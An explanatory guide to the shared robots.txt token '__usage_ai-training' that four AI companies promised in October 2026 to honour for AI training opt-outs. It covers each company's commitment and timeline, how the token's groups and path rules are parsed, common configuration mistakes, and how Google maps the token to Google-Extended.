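# The shared AI training opt-out that AI companies promised publishers in October 2026

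## What the companies promised on 30 October 2026

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, four of the largest developers of generative AI, promised to honour a shared instruction that website owners can use to refuse to have their content used for training the companies' models. Owners put the instruction in robots.txt, a text file on the website that lists which paths automated programs may fetch. Previously, an owner who wanted to refuse all four companies had to learn and apply each company's controls separately. The instruction states a preference about how the companies use content, but does not prevent anyone from copying a page. The four companies will begin to follow it at different times.

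### The four announcements

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a blog post. Anthropic's part of the news came instead from an employee's message to a technical mailing list.

John Mueller, a Search Advocate at Google, wrote the company's post for Search Central, its blog for people who run websites. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes much of the post. Google plans to let website owners state one broad choice that applies to every participating company, and to keep its own control, Google-Extended, as well. Mueller did not commit Google to a firm date, writing, "We aim to support this new control along with other AI providers in 2027."

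Microsoft's post came from Krishna Madhavan, a principal product manager at its search engine, Bing. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Microsoft adopted the shared signal for training and added a separate setting for grounding, which means giving a model web content when it answers a question. A site can therefore refuse training at Microsoft and still appear in answers from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

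The central promise of OpenAI's post, *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, is that the company "will honor" the common signal. OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary, says that its existing crawler controls will continue to apply, and encourages other AI providers to join. It limits the promise to "foundational generative AI training" and does not explain what "foundational" excludes. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* says the phrase sounds narrower than the definition of training in the document behind the signal.

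Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, wrote that document, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It describes the instruction that all four companies now say they will follow. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, and the IETF has not endorsed it. At 15:39 UTC on the same Friday, Kelley told the mailing list of AIPREF, an IETF working group on AI preferences, that he had submitted the draft. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) quotes his message, which said that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft." Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who work on search, found nothing about the signal in Anthropic's newsroom that day, so Anthropic's promise is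 the least formal of the four.

All of the companies had reasons to offer publishers something. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for allegedly using millions of its articles without permission or payment, and both companies rely on fair use, an exception to copyright. OpenAI published a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone" on the day it promised to honour the signal. Britain's competition regulator issued a code of conduct for Google in June 2026. The code requires Google to let publishers take their content out of AI search features and to get their consent before fine-tuning models on that content, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*. Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* also cites proposed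 legislation aimed at crawlers as a reason. Google told Schwartz that it was acting on feedback from publishers, civil society and regulators.

### Crawling, search indexing, grounding and training

A crawler, also called a bot, is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Search engines depend on crawlers to find out what is on the web, and AI developers now run their own.

In early 1994 the web was slow, and a few overactive robots could crash a site or run up its owner's bill. The Verge's *The rise and fall of robots.txt* describes how the software engineer Martijn Koster and other web administrators agreed on a remedy. A site's owner would post a plain text file, robots.txt, naming the robots that should stay away or the pages that were off limits, and the people who built robots would respect it. Compliance has always been voluntary, because the file can't technically stop a crawler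 from fetching the pages it lists. The IETF did not publish the rules as a formal specification, RFC 9309, until September 2022.

Those rules cover only fetching. In a video reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Illyes*, Gary Illyes of Google said that robots.txt "doesn't dictate what a system does with the data" once a crawler has collected it. Publishers' concern about AI is what companies do with the data next, and the possible uses of even one article differ widely.

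**Example: one article, three uses**

A local newspaper publishes an article about the council's vote to close the town swimming pool in March. A crawler fetches the page, and its operator keeps a copy.

*Search indexing.* The operator of a search engine records the article's words and web address. A resident who searches for the pool sees the headline, a line or two of text and a link. To learn more, she clicks the link, which brings the newspaper a visitor who may see an advertisement or subscribe.

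*Grounding.* Another resident asks a chatbot when the pool will close. The chatbot's software searches for relevant pages, finds the article and passes its text to the model with the question. The model answers from that text, perhaps with a link to the newspaper. This doesn't change the model. If the council moves the date and the newspaper updates its article, the next answer can contain the new date. Because the resident already has his answer, he may never visit the newspaper's site.

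In *training*, a developer adds the article to a very large collection of text and uses the collection to adjust the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine what it produces. The finished model works without the article, so deleting it from the website does not change the model. A year later, the model may write fluently about council budgets and public pools, partly because it was trained on thousands of articles like this one, but it will not normally link to any of them.

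The shared opt-out covers only training. It does not affect search listings or, in Kelley's design, grounding, although Google plans to apply the same opt-out to grounding in its Gemini app.

Microsoft's engineers separate search from grounding in similar terms. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing* (2026) quotes them as writing that search indexing was built "to help humans decide what to read," whereas "Grounding commits to an answer." Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for about a fifth of the internet, included all three uses in an earlier set of signals for its customers. Windows Central's *Cloudflare updates "robots.txt"* explains that site owners can answer yes or no separately for search, "ai-input" (content that goes directly into AI answers) and "ai-train". By default, Cloudflare allows search, refuses training and states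 no preference on ai-input.

Owners need a way to let a crawler in and still refuse some uses of the pages it collects, because one visit can serve several uses. Google has no special crawler for AI training. It collects pages with its ordinary crawlers, then checks the site's rule for Google-Extended, which is only a name in robots.txt, to decide whether Gemini may use them. If the newspaper blocked Google's ordinary search crawler to avoid training, it would risk its place in Google's search results.

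### One group in place of a list

Suppose the newspaper had decided in September 2026 that it wanted no part in AI training. Its robots.txt might have contained these lines:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-Agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Each pair of lines is a group. The first line contains a product token, the name of one company's crawler or control, and the second, "Disallow: /", applies the refusal to the whole site. GPTBot and ClaudeBot are crawlers, so a site uses their groups to ask OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively, not to fetch its pages at all. Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended are controls with which a site refuses the use of its pages for training, while Google and Apple can still fetch them for search. *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI* (2026),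 a Polish report on Google's announcement, describes both controls working this way for sites that use Cloudflare's setting against AI training.

The list is short but already awkward to write, because the writer has to know that the entry for Google is Google-Extended, which is not the name of any crawler. Some companies also run several crawlers. Anthropic's help page listed three (ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot) when Search Engine Journal checked it on 30 October. A crawler launched next month will be missing from the file until someone at the newspaper hears of it and adds a group.

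Microsoft is missing too, because in 2023 it built its AI opt-out on tags inside web pages. Its *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* explained how site owners could use two existing tags, NOCACHE and NOARCHIVE, to limit how Bing's chatbot and Microsoft's model training used a page. A newspaper that also wanted to refuse Microsoft therefore had to change its page templates, and at many publishers the person who does that is not the one who edits robots.txt.

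The shared opt-out needs two lines:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The name in the first line stands for a use of content and does not belong to any company. Kelley calls such a name a policy token. Every company that has agreed to honour the token can look for this one group, so the newspaper does not need to know the names of their crawlers.

Deleting the old list would still be a mistake. Apple has not joined the four companies in this promise, so the newspaper still needs the Applebot-Extended group. The newspaper also uses the GPTBot and ClaudeBot groups to ask those crawlers to stay away, which it cannot do with the shared opt-out. Google, OpenAI and Kelley have said that existing controls will keep working. Only Microsoft is withdrawing its old method, and sites that depend on NOCACHE or NOARCHIVE face deadlines in the coming months.

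Owners get nothing from the promise unless they act. According to The Straits Times' report on Microsoft's post, training is permitted by default until a publisher changes the setting.

### When each company will start

The four companies announced their support on one day but agreed on no common starting date.

| Company | Start | What the company has said |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | It will honour the preference from that day, as it crawls pages |
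| Google | Early 2027 | The blog post has "in 2027"; a note in its crawler documentation has "early 2027" |
| OpenAI | No date | It aims to implement the signal "in the coming months" |
| Anthropic | No date | It has started to implement support |

Only Microsoft gave a date that a site owner can put in a calendar, about three months after the announcement. Even then, the change will reach some sites later than others. Microsoft's wording is "as it crawls", and it has to revisit a site to learn of a preference added since its last visit. Google's more precise date comes from a note that, as Rijo found, the company added to its documentation on the day of the announcement. Google and OpenAI have promised to publish updates, and OpenAI has said that its update will include details of how it implements the signal.

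In early November TechRadar reported that none of the four companies fully honoured the signal yet, and Digiday reported that Anthropic was rolling it out. An owner can add the shared group now so that it is in place when each company begins honouring it. Until then, owners have to rely on the older, company-specific controls. The delay matters because the signal cannot undo past crawling. Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* points out that the companies already have the content of any page they crawled earlier.

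Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and is a large developer of AI models, praised the idea but made no commitment. Its head of communications, Andy Stone, wrote on X that a common signal to several providers "is an important step" and that Meta looked forward to working with other AI companies on the standards and their implementation. The full statement, which Digiday prints, includes no promise to honour the signal and no date, so site owners should not count on the shared opt-out to have any effect at Meta. It uses OpenAI's phrase "foundational generative AI training," which may hint at how narrowly Meta would want to define any later promise. Infobae's *Los sitios web podrán prohibir en un solo paso* (2026) reports that Meta had been due to introduce new commercial terms on 30 October, the day of the other companies' announcements. The terms would authorise it to take content from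 websites linked to business accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta postponed them until 20 November after publishers and regulators in Europe asked it to suspend them.

### Two errors in the press coverage

Two mistakes in news reports about the promise could lead site owners to expect too much from it.

Reports differ on how far Anthropic has adopted the opt-out signal. The Indian Express' *How a new standard could make it easier for publishers* quotes the company as saying that it "has already adopted the signal." Infobae reports the same, citing The Verge, while Engadget reports that Anthropic is already starting to support the instruction. Kelley wrote only that Anthropic had started implementing support. Search Engine Journal adds, from the same message, that he expected the work to take some time across all of Anthropic's services. A site owner who adds the shared group today may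 therefore find that Anthropic doesn't yet obey it everywhere, and there is no published date for when it will. Keeping the ClaudeBot group as well takes only two lines.

The other mistake is to say that the instruction blocks crawlers. Under Kelley's draft, the token expresses a preference about how content is used and does not affect whether a crawler may fetch it. The Straits Times headline described a "new way to block some scraping", and Engadget wrote that the new lines "will block crawlers specifically meant to gather data for AI training", though both articles say further down that crawling can continue. The Indian Express, again relying on The Verge, reported that the four companies said they would restrict their AI crawlers from accessing a site that carries the token.

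The confusion is understandable because "Disallow" means "do not fetch" in an ordinary group, but Kelley has reused the word under a name where it means "do not train". OpenAI does not promise in its post to keep a training crawler away from sites that opt out, though a company could choose to do so, and perhaps one will. Google plans to treat the shared opt-out as a refusal of Google-Extended, which has no crawler of its own for Google to hold back.

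If the newspaper adds the shared group, it should expect to still see the same crawlers in its server logs, making as many requests and using as much bandwidth as before. This will not be evidence that anyone has broken the promise. If the newspaper wants to reduce the traffic, it has to name the crawlers in groups of their own or block them at the server.

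## How to write the instruction in robots.txt

An owner can refuse AI training for a whole site by adding just the two lines already shown to robots.txt with a plain text editor. Exceptions take a few more lines. But a mistake in robots.txt produces no error message, so an owner can believe for months that they have refused training when they haven't.

The rules come from RFC 9309, which sets out how crawlers find the lines that apply to them, and Kelley's draft, which reuses nearly all of RFC 9309. Rijo notes that the draft expires on 3 May 2027, and Kelley may replace it before then, so an owner who adds the group now should check the syntax again when the companies start to honour it.

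### How a group is built

The file must be named robots.txt, in lower case, and sit at the top level of the site, for example at https://www.example.com/robots.txt. It must also use UTF-8, the standard text encoding, as The Rio Times' *How Publishers Can Protect Content From AI* explains. Most plain text editors save files this way. Word processors are a poor choice because they may add formatting or turn a hyphen into a dash.

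A group starts with one or more User-Agent lines, followed by its rules. Each rule is "Allow" or "Disallow" followed by a path, which is the part of a web address after the domain name. The rule applies to every address whose path begins with the one given, so "/press-kit/" covers everything in the press-kit folder. The group continues until the next User-Agent line that follows a rule. Blank lines make the file easier to read but do not end a group.

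If a robots.txt file has a group for a specific crawler, that crawler follows it and ignores the general group, "User-Agent: *", which is for crawlers the file does not name. Search Engine Journal's *Robots.txt Guide* gives an example in which the general group has a rule against fetching /private/. A separate group for Googlebot, Google's search crawler, contains only "Allow: /", so Googlebot may fetch /private/. To keep Googlebot out, the owner has to repeat the /private/ rule in Googlebot's group.

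According to Rijo, one of Kelley's five goals is that nobody should have to restate existing rules to express a preference. No crawler is named `__usage_ai-training`, so the same rules still apply to every crawler after the owner adds the group.

### Why the token needs no new grammar

A new kind of line for refusing training, such as "No-AI-Training: yes", has no effect until a company changes its software to look for it. Google supports four kinds of line (User-Agent, Allow, Disallow and Sitemap) and skips the rest, Search Engine Journal reports. In a Google video, Gary Illyes and his co-host showed an invented directive, "No-AI-Chicken-Training", which a parser would ignore. RFC 9309 lets other companies interpret extra lines. Companies would have to change their software to read the Content-Usage line that *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes for robots.txt.

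Kelley put the new information on the User-Agent line, which parsers already read. RFC 9309 allows letters, underscores and hyphens in a name on that line, and __usage_ai-training contains only those characters. An older parser treats it as the name of an unfamiliar crawler. Googlebot, for example, looks for "Googlebot" and skips the group.

A company that honours the token checks robots.txt twice. Its crawler first looks up its own name to see whether it may fetch a page. The company then looks up the token to see whether the owner objects to training on that page. Both lookups can use the same code for reading groups and comparing paths.

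Under RFC 9309, a crawler with no group of its own in robots.txt follows the "User-Agent: *" group. Kelley rules out that fallback for the token, so a company using an existing parser first has to check that the file contains a group for the token.

### Which rule applies to a page

The draft contains this example, which Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reproduces:

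```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

With this group, an owner refuses training on the whole site except the press kit. A page in the press kit matches both rules, since its address begins with both "/" and "/press-kit/". Under RFC 9309, the longer rule, "/press-kit/", applies, so the owner permits training on the page. "Allow" has a stronger meaning here than leaving the page out of the file, because the owner expresses, in the draft's words, "a preference in favor" of training.

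Suppose the local newspaper does want AI models to learn its history and contact details from the press kit, but not to train on its photographers' work. It adds a rule for the photos folder. Meanwhile, two of its editors disagree about the events listings, and each adds a line without noticing the other's:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
Disallow: /press-kit/photos/
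Allow: /events/
Disallow: /events/
```

| Address | Matching rules, with their length | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| /news/pool-to-close | Disallow: / (1) | Against training |
| /press-kit/history | Disallow: / (1), Allow: /press-kit/ (11) | In favour |
| /press-kit/photos/pool.jpg | Disallow: / (1), Allow: /press-kit/ (11), Disallow: /press-kit/photos/ (18) | Against training |
| /events/summer-fair | Disallow: / (1), Allow: /events/ (8), Disallow: /events/ (8) | In favour, by the rule for ties |

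The order of the lines makes no difference. When an Allow rule and a Disallow rule of equal length both match, RFC 9309 recommends following the Allow rule, and Google does so, according to Search Engine Journal. A tie therefore allows training even when the owner wants to refuse it. The newspaper has to delete "Allow: /events/", because adding a second refusal won't help.

A rule for /press-kit/ does not cover /press-kit, without the final slash, so only "Disallow: /" applies to that address, which may well be the front page of the press kit. Paths are also case-sensitive, so the rule does not cover /Press-Kit/ either. For paths with accented or non-Latin letters, Cherry Prommawin of Google recommends the percent-encoded form, in which /café/ becomes /caf%C3%A9/. Search Engine Journal quotes her as saying that Google's parser makes the conversion itself, but other crawlers "might get confused."

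An asterisk in a path stands for any run of characters, and a dollar sign marks the end of the address. "Disallow: /*.jpg$" covers every address on the site that ends in .jpg. This is a convenient way to refuse training on photographs alone, but it can be unreliable when combined with exceptions such as "Allow: /press-kit/". The pattern has only seven characters but can match a very long address, and parsers may not all measure its length the same way when comparing the two rules. Ordinary folder paths are safer wherever rules could overlap.

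An owner who cares only about one folder might write a group whose only rule is "Disallow: /archive/". In ordinary crawling, RFC 9309 treats any path without a matching rule as allowed. Kelley follows that standard as closely as he can, so a company could plausibly read the group as permission to train on everything outside the archive. An owner who doesn't mean that can add a rule for "/" as well.

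### What the group leaves open

The rule about "User-Agent: *" will surprise the owners who have tried hardest to keep AI companies out. Some sites already ask every crawler to stay away from every page:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Under Kelley's draft, the owner of such a site has expressed no preference about training. This is better for most publishers than the alternative, even though it seems perverse. Many sites use the general group to allow crawlers everywhere except shopping baskets or internal search pages. If those rules also applied to training, millions of owners could be treated as having consented to it because of rules they wrote years before anyone asked them about it.

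If a robots.txt file has no group for the token, its owner has stated no preference either way. Search Engine Journal reports that no published file had such a group when Kelley submitted his draft. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, advises owners to add the group now because "nothing already in the file counts."

The AIPREF working group calls this silence an "unknown" preference. Its draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines a list of uses and allows three values for the preference on each: allowed, disallowed or unknown. The draft does not specify what a company should do when the preference is unknown. Under the draft, companies are therefore free to train on such pages, and owners should expect them to.

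Keller and Thomson also suggest that when separate statements about the same page conflict, such as one in robots.txt and another that arrives with the page itself, the most restrictive one applies unless the company has some other way to resolve the conflict. This doesn't change the result for the newspaper's events listings, because that conflict is between two lines of a single group and is already resolved under the rule for ties.

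Because the token does not affect crawling, an owner may want to block crawlers too. If the newspaper also blocks GPTBot, its refusal under the shared token still applies to any copies that OpenAI obtains in another way.

A more specific entry in the same file can override the shared preference, even when the owner has written it correctly. According to the Polish report *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI*, the draft lets a company give its own product token priority over the shared one. An owner can therefore refuse training in general but make an exception for one company, although each company will decide how to handle conflicts.

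The other is a private agreement. If the newspaper has licensed its archive to an AI company for training, the licence will probably apply despite the refusal in robots.txt. Keller and Thomson expect this unless the agreement provides otherwise. This would let publishers that sell licences refuse everyone in robots.txt without breaking a deal. But a publisher that has granted broad rights to a syndication partner or a platform should check those contracts before relying on the token.

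### What counts as AI training

The token's name contains the words "ai-training", which Kelley defines using the AIPREF vocabulary. In version 07, dated 19 August 2026, Keller and Thomson define AI model training as using an asset "to modify the learned parameters of an AI model", if people use the model "to generate synthetic content in one or more modalities". An asset is a digital file or stream of data, such as an article or a photograph. Modalities are kinds of content, such as text, images and sound.

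The definition of training is more settled than its official status suggests. Version 07 carries a warning that its definitions section does not yet have the working group's consensus, and Search Engine Journal found a similar disclaimer in a version dated 14 September. Yet Kelley presents the definition as the one the group arrived at, and Google, in a post that Schwartz quotes, describes it as ready to use while talks continue on the rest of the vocabulary.

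Under this definition, a company is training only if its use of the content changes the parameters of a model that generates content. The table applies the definition to the newspaper's article about the swimming pool. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, when a developer uses a vast collection of data to set its parameters. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the finished model with a smaller collection.

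| What a company does with the article | AI training? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trains a chatbot's model on it | Yes | The article helps to set the parameters of a generative model |
| Fine-tunes the model on it to write better news summaries | Yes | The parameters change again, and the definition has no exception for later stages |
| Trains a model that only ranks search results | No | The parameters change, but the model generates nothing |
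| Adds it to a search index | No | No model changes |
| Grounds a chatbot's answer in it | No | The model receives the article as input but does not change |
| Trains a chatbot's model on a copy bought from a data supplier | Yes | The origin of the copy makes no difference to the definition |

The answer for ranking models holds only while companies use separate models for ranking and writing. A large language model can do both, and if a company trains one on the article to rank search results and then also uses it to write answers, the company has modified a generative model and the refusal should apply. According to notes from the IETF (2025), members of the working group asked at a meeting in London in July 2025 where classifiers belonged, since generative models can also classify. One member thought it depended on the underlying technology. The August definition depends instead on what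 people use the model for, which is easier to state but hard for anyone outside the company to check.

Members at the London meeting also asked about preference models, which are harder to classify. A preference model scores a chatbot's draft answers, and developers use the scores to adjust the chatbot. If a company trains a preference model on the newspaper's articles to reward clear reporting, it can argue that the model only gives scores and so falls outside the definition. The newspaper can reply that its articles have indirectly changed the chatbot. The wording supports either reading, so an owner can't count on the stricter one.

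Search has its own category in the vocabulary. Participants in the working group disagreed about whether search engines need to train models on pages to rank them, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). In the August version, an owner who allows search also lets companies train models for it, as long as they use those models and their output only for search. Search here means sending people to the original page with a link, and Keller and Thomson exclude summaries from it. A model that writes the AI summary above search results is therefore an ordinary generative model, and training it on the article is AI training even though the product is a search engine. Giving the article to the finished model so that it can write the summary is grounding.

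When a chatbot grounds an answer in the newspaper's article, the company may keep the conversation, including passages from the article, and train its next model on it. This is AI training under the plain wording of the definition, because the company is using the newspaper's text to change a generative model. To honour the refusal, though, the company would have to track where each passage came from.

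Copies bought from a supplier raise the same practical problem. The owner attaches the refusal to a path on a website, but the supplier may sell the article without its address or any record of the site's robots.txt. Keller and Thomson write that a company that receives a preference through a method it does not recognise "will remain ignorant of that preference." A careful buyer could look up the original address and check the live file, but the definition of training does not require this.

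### OpenAI's narrower phrase

OpenAI promised to honour the signal for "foundational generative AI training", but the August definition has no equivalent of "foundational". The working group had used a similar word in December 2025, when version 05 of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) called the category "Foundation Model Production". That category covered training or fine-tuning a foundation model, which the draft described as a large model, trained on very large numbers of assets, that people can apply to many purposes.

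In April 2026 the group provisionally agreed to remove "large" from the definition because the word was subjective, according to the IETF minutes. By August it had also dropped the term "foundation model", and the category covered models of any size that people use to generate content.

If OpenAI means "foundational" in the December sense, its promise includes fine-tuning but could leave out small or specialised generators, such as a small model that only writes headlines or a synthetic voice that reads articles aloud. If the word refers to the foundational stage of training, the promise covers pre-training but could leave out everything later, including the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a useful chatbot. The second reading would leave a much bigger gap for publishers, because well-edited articles are good material for the later stages, where developers use less data and choose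 it more carefully.

OpenAI links to both Kelley's draft and the vocabulary draft in its post, and may just have been using "foundational" loosely for the models behind its products. But Meta used the same phrase in its statement, which makes careless wording less likely.

Publishers can't use robots.txt to broaden OpenAI's promise, which is another reason to keep the GPTBot group. When OpenAI publishes the details it has promised, publishers can check whether it mentions fine-tuning and whether it limits the promise to certain kinds of models.

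### A complete file

Here is a file for the newspaper, which wants to stay in search results and refuse AI training on everything except the text of its press kit. The editors disagreed about the events listings but have decided to refuse training on those too. Crawlers ignore lines that begin with "#", which are comments for colleagues.

```
# Crawlers without a group of their own
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /admin/

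# Company-specific AI crawlers and controls
User-Agent: GPTBot
User-Agent: ClaudeBot
User-Agent: Google-Extended
User-Agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
Disallow: /press-kit/photos/

# Shared opt-out from AI training
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
Disallow: /press-kit/photos/

Sitemap: https://www.example.com/sitemap.xml
```

Google's and Bing's search crawlers have no groups of their own, so they follow the first group and may fetch everything except the admin pages. The four company-specific names share one set of rules, which is shorter than the old list's separate groups and has the same effect.

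The exception for the press kit appears under both the shared token and the companies' own crawlers. If the newspaper put it only under the shared token, GPTBot and ClaudeBot would still have instructions not to fetch the press kit, and OpenAI and Anthropic could not collect pages that the newspaper is willing to let them train on. Sasson also recommends keeping the GPTBot group and the shared group the same until OpenAI explains which rule takes precedence when they conflict.

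Anyone can read robots.txt. The Rio Times warns that the file reveals any folders a publisher lists there to keep them out of view, so publishers should protect confidential pages with a password and leave their addresses out of the file. Changes can also take time to reach crawlers, because RFC 9309 allows a crawler to use a saved copy for up to 24 hours, or longer if it can't reach the site.

### Mistakes and how to find them

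The quickest check is to open the live file in a browser and search for the exact token. Checking a local draft is not enough, because some publishing systems generate robots.txt themselves and may overwrite an editor's upload.

If the search finds nothing, the site may be relying on "User-Agent: *", which does not count. Online robots.txt testers can hide this mistake because most were built for crawlers, which follow the general group when they have no group of their own. An owner who types the token into such a tester may see "blocked" even though the site has expressed no preference.

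A misspelt token is just as easy to miss. The correct name has two underscores at the start, one underscore after "usage" and a hyphen before "training". All of these are wrong:

```
User-Agent: _usage_ai-training
User-Agent: __usage-ai-training
User-Agent: __usage_ai_training
User-Agent: usage_ai-training
```

Each of these versions is a valid name under RFC 9309, so a syntax checker will not flag it, and companies will skip the group as they would one for an unknown crawler. The last version can result from copying the token from a chat or document, because some programs read a double underscore as formatting and remove it. Capital letters should not matter, since RFC 9309 ignores case in these names, but there is no reason to use them.

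Combining the token with a crawler's name in one group can do more damage. RFC 9309 allows several User-Agent lines above one set of rules, and the rules then apply to all of them:

```
User-Agent: *
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The owner of this file has refused training, but has also asked every crawler without its own group, including search crawlers, to stay off the entire site. The server logs will show less search crawling, and pages will later disappear from search results. The opposite mistake is to add the token above an existing rule such as "Disallow: /admin/". The refusal then covers only the admin pages, so companies may train on the rest, and the owner sees neither of these warning signs.

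Blank lines can create the same problem by accident. In the next example, someone has deleted the rules for Googlebot but left its name behind:

```
User-Agent: Googlebot

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

These lines form one group, although they look like two, because a blank line does not end a group. As a result, the owner has asked Google's search crawler to stay away from the whole site. Pasting the shared group into the middle of another causes a related fault, because any rules below it then apply to the token instead of the crawler they were meant for. A new group is safest at the bottom of the file, provided the last User-Agent line above it has at least one rule.

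RFC 9309 requires parsers to merge groups with the same name, so a second group for the token does not replace the first. Suppose an owner once wrote "Allow: /" under the token and a colleague later adds a new group with "Disallow: /". The two paths are the same length, and in a tie parsers follow the "Allow" rule. Searching the file for the token will show whether it has more than one group.

Leaving out the slash reverses the meaning of the line. "Disallow:" with nothing after it restricts nothing, so a group with only that rule opts no pages out of training. The mistake is easy to miss because the word "Disallow" is still there.

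Finally, each subdomain needs its own file. The robots.txt at www.example.com does not apply to archive.example.com or photos.example.com. If the newspaper keeps its old articles on the archive subdomain and there is no robots.txt there, it has expressed no preference about training on them. The owner can find such gaps by listing every hostname that serves the site's articles, images and documents, then opening /robots.txt on each one. A "not found" page means the file is missing. If another company hosts the subdomain, as often happens with newsletters and online shops, the newspaper may have to ask that company to add the group.

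## How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will read the instruction

A correctly written group should affect only training at OpenAI and Anthropic, but at Google a newspaper that refuses training will also drop out of some of Gemini's answers. A rule for one of a company's own controls can override the shared refusal at that company.

### Google treats it as a block on Google-Extended

If a site refuses training with the shared token, Google plans to act "as if the publisher had disallowed Google-Extended," Mueller wrote in the post that Schwartz quotes. This doesn't apply to sites whose robots.txt names Google-Extended directly. For all other sites, the shared opt-out's effect at Google depends on what Google-Extended controls.

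Google-Extended controls two uses of publishers' content, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on Google's documentation as it stood in September. The first is training future Gemini models, both for Gemini Apps, which include Google's chatbot, and for Vertex AI, the cloud platform through which Google sells Gemini to developers. The second is grounding, which means giving a model content from Google's search index when it answers a prompt, in Gemini Apps and in a Vertex AI service called Grounding with Google Search.

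If the newspaper refuses training and a resident asks the Gemini app when the swimming pool will close, Google won't give the model the newspaper's article. The answer will have to come from other sites, perhaps the council's own. Google won't give the article to chatbots that businesses have built with its Vertex AI service either. Google said in evidence to the UK Parliament that if a publisher has blocked Google-Extended, "we do not use their data for grounding in these products."

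Some site owners may not know that their existing block also covers grounding. When Google announced Google-Extended in September 2023, it presented the control as a way to decide whether a site would "help improve" its AI products, which sounds like training. Google added an explicit definition of grounding to the documentation only in April 2025, after feedback from publishers, according to Rijo. An older copy of Google's crawler list already mentioned that the Vertex AI service left out pages that had disallowed Google-Extended, but few people at a newspaper would have had reason to read it.

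Ordinary search results are unaffected. Google does not use Google-Extended to decide whether a site appears in Search or how high it ranks.

Google gave Google-Extended its own documentation page on 24 November, according to Google's *Changelog*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control Documents* reports that the new description is "product-agnostic", so that it can stay the same as the technology changes, and that Google says it has not changed how it honours the control. Because the description doesn't depend on product names, it could also cover products that Google has yet to launch. Owners should reread the page when Google starts to honour the shared token, because the control may by then cover more than Gemini Apps and Vertex AI.

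### Sites that already name Google-Extended

Mueller's exception lets an owner refuse AI training in general and make a different choice for Google. But an owner who has forgotten an old rule can permit Google's training by accident. Rijo cites an analysis of Cloudflare data from 31 August 2026 that found Google-Extended in 572 Disallow rules and 267 Allow rules, so nearly a third of those rules gave permission. If a site already allows Google-Extended on all its pages and its owner adds the shared refusal, Google will follow the permission.

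A rule that covers only part of a site is harder to spot. Perhaps the newspaper blocked Google-Extended from its archive in 2024 and now adds the shared group:

```
User-Agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /archive/

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

This site has specified Google-Extended, so Mueller's sentence, read plainly, means Google will follow only that group. Google could then train on everything outside the archive, even though the owner has just refused training on the whole site. Google might instead combine the two groups path by path, but Mueller didn't say so. The newspaper can avoid the ambiguity by changing the older rule to "Disallow: /".

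It is also unclear how Google will handle exceptions in the shared group. Kelley's design works path by path, so if the newspaper refuses training everywhere except the press kit, Google will presumably treat Google-Extended as blocked everywhere except there. But Mueller wrote only about a website that opts out, not about exceptions. Google-Extended accepts rules for individual paths, and the complete file shown earlier lists the same paths under both names, so the result is the same however Google handles exceptions.

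### AI Overviews and AI Mode have a separate control

Google's search engine has its own generative features. AI Overviews are summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. Both use grounding, but blocking Google-Extended does not remove a site from them, and the shared opt-out will not either.

The control for these features is in Search Console, Google's free service for site owners, under "Settings" and then "Search generative AI". Google's *Search generative AI control* describes the choices. Every site is included by default. If an owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to it in the generative features and stops using its content to ground their answers, usually within a day or two, though cached content can take longer. The site stays in the ordinary search listings, and Google doesn't use the choice to rank it. An AI Overview about the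 pool may still appear, and may look much like the newspaper's article, because Google can write it from other sites.

Search Console applies the setting to a "property", meaning a site or part of a site that the owner has registered. The setting for a property covering the whole domain example.com also applies to archive.example.com and every folder, unless someone changes it lower down. A property registered as https://www.example.com/ covers only addresses that begin that way, so excluding it leaves archive.example.com included. An owner can also register a single folder and exclude only that.

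Google built the control under pressure from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. According to PPC Land's timeline, Google said in January 2026 that it was exploring ways for sites to opt out. In February a senior executive called the work a "huge engineering project", because Google had to remove pages from the AI features without affecting their ordinary rankings. In March Google told the CMA that it was developing specific controls. The CMA imposed a binding requirement in June, and Google began testing the control with a limited group of sites that month. Google released it worldwide in August, according to Search Engine Journal.

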